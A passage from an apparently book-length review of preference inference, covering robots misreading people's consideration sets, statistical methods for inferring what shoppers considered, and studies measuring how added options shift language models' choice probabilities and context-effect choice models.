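In every experiment described so far, the researchers knew which options people were choosing from, but someone who learns preferences by watching people's everyday lives usually doesn't. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches a person shop for peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain packet that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes that she compared the two, so it infers that she likes flashy packaging and is happy to pay more for fewer peanuts.

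In marketing research, a person's consideration set is the set of options she actually evaluates. Researchers often model people as first narrowing down the options and then choosing among those left. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) traces this two-stage model back to 1969 and notes that online platforms can influence the narrowing through search rankings, filters and sponsored placement.

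A small invented calculation shows what the robot gets wrong. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the flashy packet is worth 1 more to the shopper than the plain one, or the plain one is worth 1 more. If she had compared both, the logit model would give her a 73 per cent chance of buying the flashy packet in the first case and a 27 per cent chance in the second. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence that she prefers the flashy packet rises from 50 per cent to

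$$\frac{0.5\times 0.73}{0.5\times 0.73+0.5\times 0.27}=0.73.$$

But she considered only one packet, so she would have bought it whichever hypothesis was true. The robot should have given the purchase a probability of 100 per cent under both hypotheses, which would have left its confidence at 50 per cent. The error grows if she overlooks the plain packet every week, because each purchase adds 1 to the log-odds. After five weeks the robot is 99 per cent sure of a hypothesis that her purchases give it no evidence for.

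### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues use a framework called reward-rational choice, which treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a menu. It models these choices with the logit formula, plus a setting for how reliably the person picks the better option. Researchers still use the framework, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). The formula divides by a sum over the whole menu, so the robot has to assume a menu to use it. When the robot asks a person which of two routes is better, the menu is those two routes, but when she demonstrates a task, the menu is everything she might have done, and the robot's designers have to guess what that includes.

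If the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, the mistake is obvious, and the robot can fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues study mistakes that are harder to notice. They classify these by whether the person considered the best option, and by whether the robot's assumed menu is too small, too large or partly different from hers. The table gives an invented example of each kind, in a shop that also sells a tiny packet. The shopper would like the plain packet best and the tiny one least.

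| Class | Shopper compares | Robot assumes she compared | She buys | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Plain, flashy, tiny | Plain, flashy | Plain | Plain beats flashy (true) |
| A2 | Plain, flashy | Plain, flashy, tiny | Plain | Plain beats flashy and tiny (both true) |
| A3 | Plain, flashy | Plain, tiny | Plain | Plain beats tiny (true) |
| B2 | Flashy, tiny | Plain, flashy, tiny | Flashy | Flashy beats plain (false) and tiny (true) |
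| B3 | Flashy, tiny | Plain, flashy | Flashy | Flashy beats plain (false) |

If the robot's assumed menu is wrong only because it leaves out options the shopper considered, it can't contain a best option that she missed, so there is no class B1. The original peanut shopper belongs to B2, but she considered only one packet, so the robot learns nothing true from her choice to offset its error.

### The gridworld experiments

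Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four simulated worlds. Each was a 20-by-20 grid with varying amounts of lava and a goal in the corner opposite the start. The reward for a route depended on how much lava it crossed, how long it took and whether it reached the goal, which was worth 2. The robot knew the value of the goal but not how the person felt about lava or delay. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her menu. The robot then inferred her wishes twice, once with her true menu and once with a wrong one. For each class, the researchers drew 24 pairs of menus at random.

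They measured regret, the reward, by the person's true standards, that the robot lost by planning its own route with the wrong menu. Median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong menu often didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. When the person had considered the best route, average regret was close to zero, at 0.04 if the robot's menu was too small, −0.04 if it was too large and −0.001 if it was partly different. When the person had missed the best route, average regret was 0.23 with a menu that was too large and 2.06 with one that was partly different. The largest regret was 24.7, more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal. That one case accounts for half of the 2.06, so the average is a poor measure of how often this kind of error does serious damage.

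In one of their examples, a person had two poor routes to choose from and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a menu that left out her other route and included better ones she hadn't considered. On that menu, her route was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth. When the robot assumed a larger menu that included both of her routes, it correctly inferred that she disliked lava but still thought she liked taking longer.

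The error in a fifth world was more realistic. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided lava but ended elsewhere. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot treated this as a rejection of the lava-free route. This one extra route produced a regret of 0.666, a third of the value of the goal.

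The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when the robot's beliefs are more spread out. In the goal example, the entropy with the right menu minus the entropy with the wrong one was −0.614, so the robot was less certain than it would have been with the right menu, as well as badly mistaken. In the random worlds, robots that assumed too large a menu also tended to be less certain than they should have been, whereas the extra packet of peanuts made the robot more certain. Freedman and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it means you can't tell from a robot's confidence whether it has the right menu.

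### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel on average. Let $V(C,c)$ be the reward the robot earns if it sees the choice $c$ and assumes the menu was $C$. If the true menu is $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, its regret is $V(X,c)-V(Y,c)$. Swapping the true and assumed menus flips the sign. So average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either menu and the two mistakes are equally likely.

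A robot that assumes the wrong menu can do better than one that assumes the right menu, as class A2 in the table shows. The shopper never compared the plain packet with the tiny one, but a robot that assumes she did will reach a true conclusion by luck.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The peanut shopper might well have bought the plain packet if she had noticed it, so the theorem doesn't cover her. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be balanced, because a robot whose designers assume people consider everything available will err only by including options that people missed.

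Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed menu, which makes the disastrous B3 cases less likely. That seems reasonable for avoiding the worst outcomes, but when the person had considered the best route, menus that were too large gave an average benefit of only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The peanut and goal examples both involve menus that were too large. The researchers acknowledge that random menus are not a realistic model of what people overlook.

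### A context effect or a wrong record

The robot's mistake about peanuts comes from its wrong record of the menu, not from a context effect. The shopper's values stay the same throughout, and if the robot corrects the record to a menu of one packet, it no longer infers the false preference. In the olive oil experiment, the researchers knew exactly which bottles people saw, but the measured gap between the two full bottles still changed by more than 2.2.

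It can be hard to tell from choices alone whether a person rejected an option or didn't notice it. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) note in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that attention can explain any set of choice shares, whatever people's preferences are. In Simonson and Tversky's three-camera menu, for example, each person may have noticed only the camera they chose. That is far-fetched for a questionnaire listing three cameras, but less so for a supermarket shelf. A decoy could also work partly by drawing attention to its target.

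An accurate record of the options each person saw can still be misleading if people with different tastes see different menus. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a food delivery app that lists a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria. Half of its users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app then adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers but only 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. Among users who don't see the new restaurant, 10 per cent order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 90 per cent among users who do. The log-odds of sushi over pizza are −2.20 in the first group and 2.20 in the second, which looks like a very large decoy effect, although the new restaurant hasn't changed anyone's order.

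Wang proves that any pattern of choices can arise in this way from people with fixed preferences. Analysts can narrow the possibilities if they also know how often each menu appeared. In the restaurant example, they can work out that exactly half of all users would choose the original sushi place without the new restaurant on the list, and between 45 and 50 per cent would choose it with the new one there, so adding the new restaurant can't have increased the sushi place's share. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning menus at random.

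### Inferring what people considered

In *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) reproduced the peanut error with real people. They gave 149 Yale students \$25 each and had them make 50 choices among ten goods from the campus bookshop. One of the choices counted for real. Each screen showed a random selection of the goods, usually between two and seven. They varied the prices and made a good more likely to appear when its price was higher.

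They then analysed the 7,450 choices in three ways. First, they used the true menus. Second, they assumed that students had considered all ten goods every time. Third, they used only prices and choices, and estimated the chance that each good had been on the screen. They used two statistical methods for this third analysis, so the last column of the table has two figures.

| Quantity | True menus | All ten goods assumed | Menus inferred |
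|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a good's utility per extra dollar of price | −0.173 | −0.054 | −0.196 or −0.157 |
| Utility gap between a less often shown good and the reference good, at equal prices | 0.37 | −1.41 | 1.47 or 0.61 |
| Change in log-odds of appearing on screen, per extra dollar | 0.15 | – | 0.137 or 0.133 |

Assuming that students considered the full menu made them seem less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. For two otherwise equally attractive goods priced \$10 apart, the true estimate implies that 85 per cent of students would buy the cheaper one, but the mistaken estimate implies 63 per cent. The mistake also reversed the sign of the gap between the two goods in the second row. Inferring the menus corrected the sign and gave an estimate close to the true effect of price, but the size of the gap remained uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.4.

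The method relies on a symmetry. In a logit model in which everyone considers everything, raising the price of good A by a dollar moves as many buyers to good B as raising the price of B by a dollar moves to A. If a higher price also makes a good more noticeable, the two numbers differ, and researchers can use the difference to infer how price affects attention. The experiment was a favourable test because the researchers generated the menus by the same kind of process their model assumed. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) also shows that the symmetry can fail when people consider everything, if their income affects which good they choose. It can hold when people overlook some goods, as long as prices don't change what they notice.

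Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied the same approach to Medicare Part D, the prescription drug insurance programme for older Americans. In their data, 94 per cent of people kept the previous year's plan. A model that assumes everyone considered all of the roughly 12 available plans implies a utility gap of 5.26 in favour of the current plan, equivalent to a switching cost of \$1,224. When the model allowed for inattention, the gap fell to 1.81 and the cost to \$287, and it estimated that the average person considered about two plans. Much of the apparent preference for the current plan may therefore be inattention. Nobody recorded which plans people had considered, so these estimates cannot be checked directly, as they could in the bookshop experiment.

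Another approach is to treat the options a person has chosen over time as the ones she considered. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options. The estimated ratio between two taste weights had a bias of 32 per cent under the assumption that everyone had considered all 100 options. Using each person's latest choice and five earlier ones instead cut the bias to 4.6 per cent, which was within the range of chance. When the options' attributes changed between choices, the bias was −13 per cent with five earlier choices and −1 per cent with 40.

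The ratio can be estimated accurately even when the menu is very incomplete. With fixed attributes and 40 past choices, almost none of the simulated people had chosen all ten of the options they considered, and the most common number was five. Utility gaps are estimated less accurately. With five past choices, the estimate of a taste weight whose true value was 0.5 averaged 0.185. A researcher could correctly estimate how people trade one attribute against another and still greatly underestimate how strongly they prefer one option to another, as measured in log-odds.

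Developers of recommender systems face a similar problem, which they call exposure bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that people may not have clicked on an item because they never saw it. A common correction gives extra weight to comparisons involving items that people seldom see. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, applied this method to an online wine shop's sales records and predicted purchases better than a benchmark based on popularity. However, they counted a customer who bought one type of wine and not another as preferring the first. If she never noticed the second, she didn't compare them, and weighting can't change that. The correction also has no data to reweight when nobody sees an item. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that one standard version is unbiased only if people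 have some chance of examining every relevant item.

These methods can recover only so much from choices and prices. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that if people's consideration sets stay fixed as prices change, a model in which they overlook a product fits the data exactly as well as one in which they consider it and dislike it. A subsidy large enough to make everyone who noticed the plain packet want it could distinguish the two, because anyone who still didn't take it must have overlooked it. This works only if the subsidy doesn't itself attract attention, which is hard to imagine in a shop. Bhattacharya and Martin also show that economists can calculate what a price rise costs consumers without knowing which products they considered. A robot deciding whether to bring home the plain packet has a harder problem, because it needs to know what the shopper would have chosen if she had seen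 both.

Cheung and colleagues make some progress by assuming that analysts know which options advertisers or platforms highlighted, and that attention follows certain rules. In simulations with five options, using data generated by their own model, they recovered between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences on average. The method gives only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

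A robot can avoid much of this inference by asking the person questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that works out what a person's demonstrations left unclear, then asks her to compare particular alternatives. The robot knows which options it offered her, but her answers could still depend on comparisons she saw earlier, as people's choices of computers and tyres did.

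## AI models as choosers: do added options move their odds?

In most of the studies so far, people made the choices and AI systems learned from them. But AI models now make many choices too, when they shop for people, stand in for survey respondents, or label the data that other models train on. GPT-4 did the last of these when it took the annotators' role in the Oppenheimer experiment. If a model's odds of choosing one option over another depend on what else is on the list, so will any preference strength calculated from its choices, even if the preferences of the people involved are stable.

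Models can respond more strongly than people to how a choice is presented. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents built on 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. Prices, ratings, viewing order and labels such as "best seller" each moved people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, but some agents' choices by more than 90. The main experiments always offered two products, so they don't show how adding a third would affect choices.

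A language model can violate IIA even though it chooses with the same exponential formula as the logit model. To choose between options labelled A, B and C, it calculates a score for each letter and uses the formula to turn the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the match with the logit model is exact, with the scores as utilities and a setting called temperature as the amount of noise. Within one prompt, the odds of A to B depend only on their two scores. But the list of options is part of the prompt, so when someone adds option C, the model recalculates the scores for A and B, and nothing in the formula keeps them the same.

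### One more label on Jev's list

Jev is a commercial model that sorts text into categories. A caller sends it a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls to Jev. The texts were news stories and customer queries, and the options were possible topics or purposes.

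For each text, the researchers compared the correct label with the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. If a customer asks where her new card is, for example, the correct label might be "card arrival" and the wrong one "card delivery estimate". They then added a third label, which was either from an unrelated subject, picked at random from the same set, similar to the correct label, similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They measured shifts only for the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where both original labels already had a probability of at least 5 per cent.

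Jev's probabilities vary slightly when it gets the same question twice, so the log-odds would seem to move even if the third label did nothing. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice and calculated

$$y=(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in log-odds when the third label is added, $n_3$ is the difference in log-odds between the two runs of the three-option menu, and $n_2$ is the same difference for the two-option menu. Each difference between runs contains the noise of both runs, so half the sum of $n_3^2$ and $n_2^2$ equals, on average, what noise adds to $(\Delta L)^2$. If $\Delta L$ is 0.4, $n_3$ is 0.2 and $n_2$ is 0.1, then $y$ is 0.16 − 0.025, or 0.135. The researchers averaged $y$ over all the texts and took the square root to get the typical size of the real shift, regardless of direction.

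| Added label | Typical shift, banking queries | Typical shift, general queries | Average shift towards correct label | Probability of added label, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Resembles the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Resembles the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
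| Paraphrases the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

The average shifts combine both sets of queries and come from menus that list the added label last. Adding a label with a probability of one in a thousand typically moved the gap by 0.2, although under Luce's axiom an option that nobody picks should change nothing.

For the first four kinds of label, the average shift was much smaller than the typical shift, because the new label widened some gaps and narrowed others. Checking IIA by averaging over many questions would therefore show little effect from adding a random label, even though the gap for any single question typically shifts by 0.2. Jev's top choice was steadier. Across all the banking queries, it changed in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when the new label was not a paraphrase, and in 15 per cent when it was.

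Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer moved Jev's log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10, which is a similarity effect. A decoy effect would have moved them away from it, by making the wrong answer look better in comparison. Labels resembling the correct answer made no detectable difference when they came last. When they came first, they moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10, as a decoy effect would. But labels resembling the wrong answer also helped the correct label more when they came first, by 0.18, so reading a similar label first may simply make Jev favour the correct answer.

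This is only a partial test of the decoy effect, because the options are labels, with no price or quality rating on which one could dominate another. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of menus with dominated and middle options to future work.

### Two wordings of the same answer

The paraphrase, like the blue bus, nearly duplicates an existing option. Luce's rule and Tversky's elimination by aspects make opposite predictions about its effect, and both predictions can be calculated from Jev's average probabilities before the paraphrase was added.

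| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| After, by elimination | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After, from Jev | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the two wordings of the wrong answer did not split the rest equally. The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.365, about half of the 0.69 predicted.

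Most of this distortion disappears if the two wordings count as one answer. The log-odds of the correct label, taken over both wordings together, fell by only 0.11. It therefore makes sense to merge duplicates before calculating a gap, though this requires recognising them first. The wording itself also matters, since the paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of the texts.

### Longer lists

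Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list to up to 255 labels. When the extra labels came from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 with four labels, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. When the extra labels came from the same subject until there were no more, the typical shift reached 0.80. A shift of 1 is larger than the gap of 0.85 between the two bicycles, and would turn a 70 per cent share into 46 or 86 per cent, depending on its direction.

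With 255 labels in the list, the unrelated ones together received only 6.8 per cent of the probability, but they still moved the log-odds away from the correct label by an average of 0.31. Jev's accuracy over all the texts fell from 85 to 81 per cent.

The shifts remained when the researchers gave the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and put their meaning in a description. This suggests that Jev's score for each option depends on the others shown, although the researchers inferred this from its answers and did not examine its workings. Separate questions in the same call did not affect one another. Adding as many as 128 unrelated questions, or one about either of the two labels, changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. Simonson and Tversky's participants, by contrast, used the exchange rate from one pair of computers to judge the next.

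### Scoring each option alone

One remedy is to drop the list of labels and ask about each label separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev yes/no questions, such as whether the text was about card arrival, and compared the probabilities of "yes". With up to 128 labels, the typical shift was at most 0.02.

The yes/no method, which picks the label with the highest probability of "yes", was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. With 128 labels, the yes/no method was correct 69 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the full-list choice. Ties explain little of the difference.

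Two other systems, both baselines, show the same tension. Kev-4B, a small model, scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. The other, a small Qwen model, reads the whole list in its prompt. The accuracy figures below are lower than those above because they cover only texts with two plausible labels.

| System | Typical shift from one added label | Accuracy with 2 labels | Accuracy with 255, mostly unrelated |
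|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 75% | 58% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 73% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 55% | 50% |

Kev-4B comes close to satisfying IIA, so adding options barely changes its odds between the existing ones. Constant odds are useful for measurement, but they don't make a model good at choosing. Kev-4B has the fault that Debreu found in Luce's rule, which is that a near-copy of one option also takes probability from the others. When the list included a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct answer lost nearly as much probability as Luce's rule predicts. Kev-4B's accuracy also fell the most as the list grew, because every extra label took some of the probability.

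The 8.7-point loss in accuracy could be measured only because each text had a correct label. If Jev were judging which of several holidays a customer would like best, nobody could measure how much accuracy was lost by asking separate questions. A yes/no answer also measures something different from a choice. If two labels both fit a text well, their probabilities of "yes" will be nearly equal even if one is clearly the better fit. The ratio of those probabilities is stable, but it may not measure the utility gap a researcher wants.

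### Portfolios and the IIA index

Buchanan and Foster tested preferences, which have no correct answers. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, one might offer 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers then added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk, such as 4 per cent with a standard deviation of 25. Because both original portfolios beat it, it is not a decoy for either one.

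They measured the result with an index,

$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios. The index is 1 if the log-odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change grows. It ignores direction, so it can't show whether the added portfolio helped the safer option or the riskier one.

The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published results. The first reverses the formula to give a minimum for the average shift. It is a minimum because of the formula's shape and because the published index is an average over many menus. The second converts that figure into percentage points of expected return, using the estimated effect of one extra point on each model's scores.

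| Model | IIA index | Shift in log-odds, at least | Same shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
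| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal their models' scores, so Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' probabilities by asking each three-option question 50 times. The index lacks the kind of noise correction used in the Jev study, so chance accounts for some of the apparent shift in those four models.

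Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best index and Gemma 4 the worst, but their order reverses in the last column. Llama's scores hardly respond to anything. One extra point of return raises its log-odds by about 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma, so even a small shift is large relative to Llama's preferences. As with the two bicycles, log-odds also depend on noise, so a noisier chooser can look more consistent on an index that uses log-odds alone.

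Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of the portfolios is relatively stable but the intensity of their preferences is not. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models preferred it, and their rankings seldom formed cycles. A menu can therefore change the measured strength of a preference considerably without changing which option a model prefers.

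They also suggest that models that fail IIA tend to be biased towards one position on the list, which they measured by offering two identical portfolios. The full results support this only weakly. The correlation between the two scores across the 12 models is about 0.24, and Gemma 2 has one of the lowest IIA scores even though it chooses fairly evenly between identical portfolios.

Training can reduce how much added options move a model's odds. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen level of risk aversion. When they also penalised several kinds of inconsistency, including changes in the odds after a dominated portfolio appeared, the index rose from 0.36 to 0.95 in one version and from 0.59 to 0.80 in the other. The improvement is clearer in points of return, where the shift fell from at least 4.1 to roughly 0.1 and 0.6, than in comparison with the original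 model's index of 0.92. They tested the trained models on new menus of the same kind, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to clones or middle options.

In another trial, training the first version to give scores four times as large lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.50. Scaling up the scores alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80, so the added portfolio had also become more disruptive relative to the model's preferences.

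### Decoy and compromise tests with products

Earlier tests of the decoy effect in language models followed the 1982 format. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) described frying pans, phones, cars and property by price and quality rating, and measured how much a decoy changed the target's share of choices. They compared base language models with versions trained further to follow instructions.

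Adding a decoy for the more expensive product raised that product's share by 3 points in the basic Mistral model and 24 in Mistral-Instruct, the instruction-trained version. In GPT-4, the share rose by 38 points, far above the average of 9 in the 1982 group comparison. Decoys for the cheaper product changed its share by only −3 points in Mistral-Instruct and 5 in GPT-4, but raised it by 20 in Flan-T5, an instruction-trained Google model.

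Some of the other scores are weak evidence about context effects. The oldest GPT-3 model almost always chose whichever option came last. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so the decoy had little room to raise that share, which instead fell by 18 points when the decoy was added. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction training amplifies biases. Their results as a whole make this plausible, but it is less clear for the decoy effect alone.

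Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared a model's choices directly with people's. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate individual survey respondents, giving it each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and telling it to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". In one part of the study, 501 people and their simulated counterparts each chose from a pair of products, from a menu with a decoy and from a menu with an extreme option. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described by price and quality in wording that could not have been in the model's training data.

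The decoy made people more likely to choose the target (p = 0.01). The simulated shoppers chose the target less often when the decoy was shown, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). In the compromise test, adding the extreme option had no overall effect on people, although those who took longest to answer chose the middle option more often. The simulated shoppers chose the middle option significantly less often when the extreme option was shown.

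Peng and colleagues count the missing effects as a sign of "hyper-rationality". A simpler explanation may be that the simulated shoppers chose the target far more often than people did on all three kinds of menu, which left less room for a rise, as with Flan-T5. The researchers also modelled how often respondents chose the target rather than how they divided between the target and its rival. An attractive third product lowers the target's share of all choices even in the logit model, so the fall in the compromise test may be ordinary competition. For the same reason, people could have shown a compromise effect in the target's share relative to its rival without its appearing in the analysis.

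### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models were not consistently harder to sway in Buchanan and Foster's results. On their index, the larger Llama and the larger Qwen did worse than the smaller ones. Measured in points of return, the larger Llama did better than the smaller one, and the two Qwens were about equal.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether model size and reasoning change how much the wording of a question affects a model's choice. One version of a question might describe the purchase as a treat and another as a routine replacement. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive to the wording than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two. These results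 give no reason to expect that scale or reasoning will make models less sensitive to how a choice is presented, but they are not evidence about added options because every question offered two products.

### Models in place of people

A company that surveyed only the simulated shoppers would have overestimated the target's popularity and concluded that the decoy did not help it, although it did among the real people they represented. Giving the model hundreds of facts about each person did not prevent these errors. It correctly predicted 58 per cent of individual choices from the pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

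A model that shows a human effect may only be reproducing its training text. Peng and colleagues also tested default effects, in which people tend to keep whatever option they start with. On a famous question about organ donation, the simulated respondents showed a strong effect and the real ones showed none. On a newly worded question about green energy, only the real respondents showed an effect. GPT-4's large decoy effect appeared on questions closely modelled on the 1982 experiment, so it may also come from training text.

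The experiments with models therefore can't show whether, or how much, people's preferences depend on the menu, but they show that a model can add a menu effect of its own. When a model labels data on people's behalf, its 0.2 or 1.0 becomes an error in the record of what they want. If the model is a shopping agent, a change in its odds can change what the customer receives, even if she never sees the list of options.

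Such errors are much easier to look for in a model than in a person. A researcher can give a model the same pair in a fresh session as often as necessary, with and without a third option, and it won't remember its earlier answers, as the students in the 1982 experiment may have. Rajput and colleagues' main run cost \$6.79. To find out how much of a model's shift people share, researchers would also have to give people the same menus, a comparison that Rajput and colleagues list as future work.

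## Choice models with context terms: can a fixed utility gap be recovered?

When an added option shifts the odds between two others, a researcher can measure the shift and include it in the model. Each option's utility then consists of a base utility, which is the same on every menu, and adjustments for the other options on display. These models often predict choices better than the logit model does, but better prediction does not establish that the base utilities are people's underlying preferences with the menu's influence removed.

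### A term for every group of rivals

The idea goes back to Batsell and Polking (1985), in *A New Class of Market Share Models*, who estimated how competing products affect one another's market shares without modelling how people choose. Their formula described the logarithms of ratios between shares. Later researchers rewrote it in terms of utilities, so that the utility of option $j$ on menu $S$ is

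$$u_j(S)=v_j+\sum_{k} v_j(k)+\sum_{\{k,l\}} v_j(k,l)+\cdots$$

Here $v_j$ is the base utility of $j$, and $v_j(k)$ is the effect on $j$ of having $k$ on the menu. The term $v_j(k,l)$ is the joint effect of $k$ and $l$ on $j$ beyond their separate effects, and the sums run over the other options in $S$. On a menu of A, B and D, for example, A's utility is $v_A+v_A(B)+v_A(D)+v_A(B,D)$. The logit formula gives the choice probabilities, with $u_j(S)$ in place of a fixed utility. With all its terms, the decomposition can reproduce any set of choice shares in which no share is zero, so it rules nothing out until the researcher drops some terms.

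Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use these terms to express the three context effects. The term $v_A(D)$ is positive if D is a decoy for A and negative if D takes share from A by resembling it. In a compromise effect, A lies between the extremes C and D, and $v_A(C,D)$ is positive.

Only differences between context terms can be estimated from choices. A decoy that adds 0.39 to the utility of the \$900 bicycle changes the odds between the two original bicycles as much as one that subtracts 0.39 from the utility of the \$500 bicycle. In the invented bicycle shares, the third bicycle's effect on the \$900 model's utility minus its effect on the \$500 model's is 0.39 for the decoy, 0.25 for the extreme option and −0.57 for the similar one.

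The compromise effect is also harder to tell from the others than it looks from the notation. With only three options in total, a model with just base utilities and the effects of single options can reproduce any pattern of choices. It has five adjustable numbers to match five independent log-odds, one from each pair and two from the menu of three. Simonson and Tversky's camera results can therefore be modeled with a term for the two extremes together, or with only the \$470 camera's separate effects on the other two.

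The number of terms grows very quickly, and with 20 options the full decomposition has more than nine million free parameters. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, keep only the base utilities and the effects of single options, which leaves 379. Their "low-rank" version has fewer still because it calculates every effect from two short lists of numbers for each option, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. DeepHalo is a neural network that can include the effects of larger groups, up to a size the researcher sets. It can also work from features such as price and travel time.

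### How well the models predict

Seshadri and colleagues used two surveys of travel around San Francisco, covering 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips. Each record lists the travel options a person had and the one they chose. The test rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). They also held out a fifth of the records, and every low-rank version predicted these better than both the logit model and a mixture of logit models, which allows for groups of people with different tastes.

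Zhang and colleagues later compared the logit model, a model with single-option effects, and DeepHalo on the same surveys and on bookings at a hotel. The percentages below, calculated from their results, show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, in records held out from training.

| Data | Records | Logit | Single-option effects | DeepHalo |
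|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 2,310 | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips | 3,157 | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Commutes | 5,029 | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

Single-option effects account for most of the improvement in all three cases. On the shopping trips, letting DeepHalo model effects beyond those of pairs of options hardly improved its fit.

Two larger data sets included features of the options. For 81,086 trips in London, the typical probability was 42.1 per cent with the logit model, 50.5 with the best model without context effects and 52.6 with DeepHalo. Most of DeepHalo's gain over the logit model therefore came from using cost, travel time and the traveller's details more flexibly. For 275,609 hotel bookings on Expedia, with up to 38 hotels on a menu, the typical probability was 7.2 per cent with the logit model, 7.6 with the best model without context effects and 8.0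 with DeepHalo.

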